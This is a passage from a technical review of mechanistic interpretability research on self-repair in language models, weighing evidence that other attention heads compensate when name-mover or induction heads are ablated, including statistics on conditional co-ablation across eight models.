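The comparison with IOI is also limited because the two tasks measure accuracy differently. A model that has lost most of its preference between two names would still score about 50% on a choice between them. In the repetition task, the model must pick the exact name from its whole vocabulary, so a similar loss of information could bring its accuracy close to zero.

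These experiments identify copying heads in GPT-2 xl, Pythia and Llama but do not test for backup heads. Testing for them would mean removing only the few heads with the largest direct effects on IOI prompts, then measuring and freezing the remaining name copiers.

### Compensation in other mechanisms

Gong and colleagues provide evidence from eight models in six architecture families, all outside the GPT-2 family. They studied induction heads, not name movers. An induction head helps continue a sequence that has appeared before. When "A" appears again after an earlier "A B", the head attends to the earlier "B" and helps the model predict "B" again. This involves copying, but the copied token can be anything, and the model does not have to choose between two names.

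The study used conditional co-ablation, which looks for heads that matter more once a chosen set has been ablated. It tested whether adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit made the circuit respond more like the full model. It used separate data for finding the heads, setting up the comparison and evaluating it, and every selection method was given the same number of heads.

The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did better than a random set of the same size in all eight models. If each comparison were a coin toss, they would win all eight only once in 256 times. The result is useful, but random heads are easy to beat because most of them have nothing to do with repeated sequences.

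A harder comparison is with each model's next induction heads, which do the same kind of work. Conditional co-ablation gave the larger improvement in five of the eight models. By the same coin-toss calculation, five or more wins would happen by chance about 36% of the time. The method can find relevant heads in other models, but this experiment does not clearly show that it does better than choosing more heads of the same type.

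The selected heads also may not all be backups. The results for GPT-2 small showed that this kind of test cannot identify a backup by itself, and the eight models have no established list of backup heads to compare against.

In a separate experiment, Gong and colleagues tested whether conditional growth predicts repair when the missing heads are not name movers. They used four groups of primary heads, scoring name movers and S-inhibition heads on IOI, and induction heads and duplicate token heads on repeated sequences. After removing the primary heads, they measured each remaining head's repair by freezing that head alone. They then ranked the heads by repair and by conditional co-ablation, using different prompts for each measurement, and compared the two rankings.

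The rankings agreed to some extent in 11 of 12 cases, including cases from all four groups. The agreement was weak, though, averaging 0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201), where 0 means no agreement and 1 means a perfect match. This may be partly because many heads do almost no repair, which would make their order mostly noise. A high conditional co-ablation score is better treated as a reason to test a head than as proof that it repairs the damage.

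The remaining evidence of compensation in other models comes from tasks less similar to name copying. Ahmad and colleagues studied larger models classifying statements as true or false, and Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text, where a removed head could have been doing many different things.

McGrath and colleagues studied whole attention layers and factual recall in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Their results show that compensation can occur in a much larger model than GPT-2 small, but not which heads are responsible or whether the same would happen with names.
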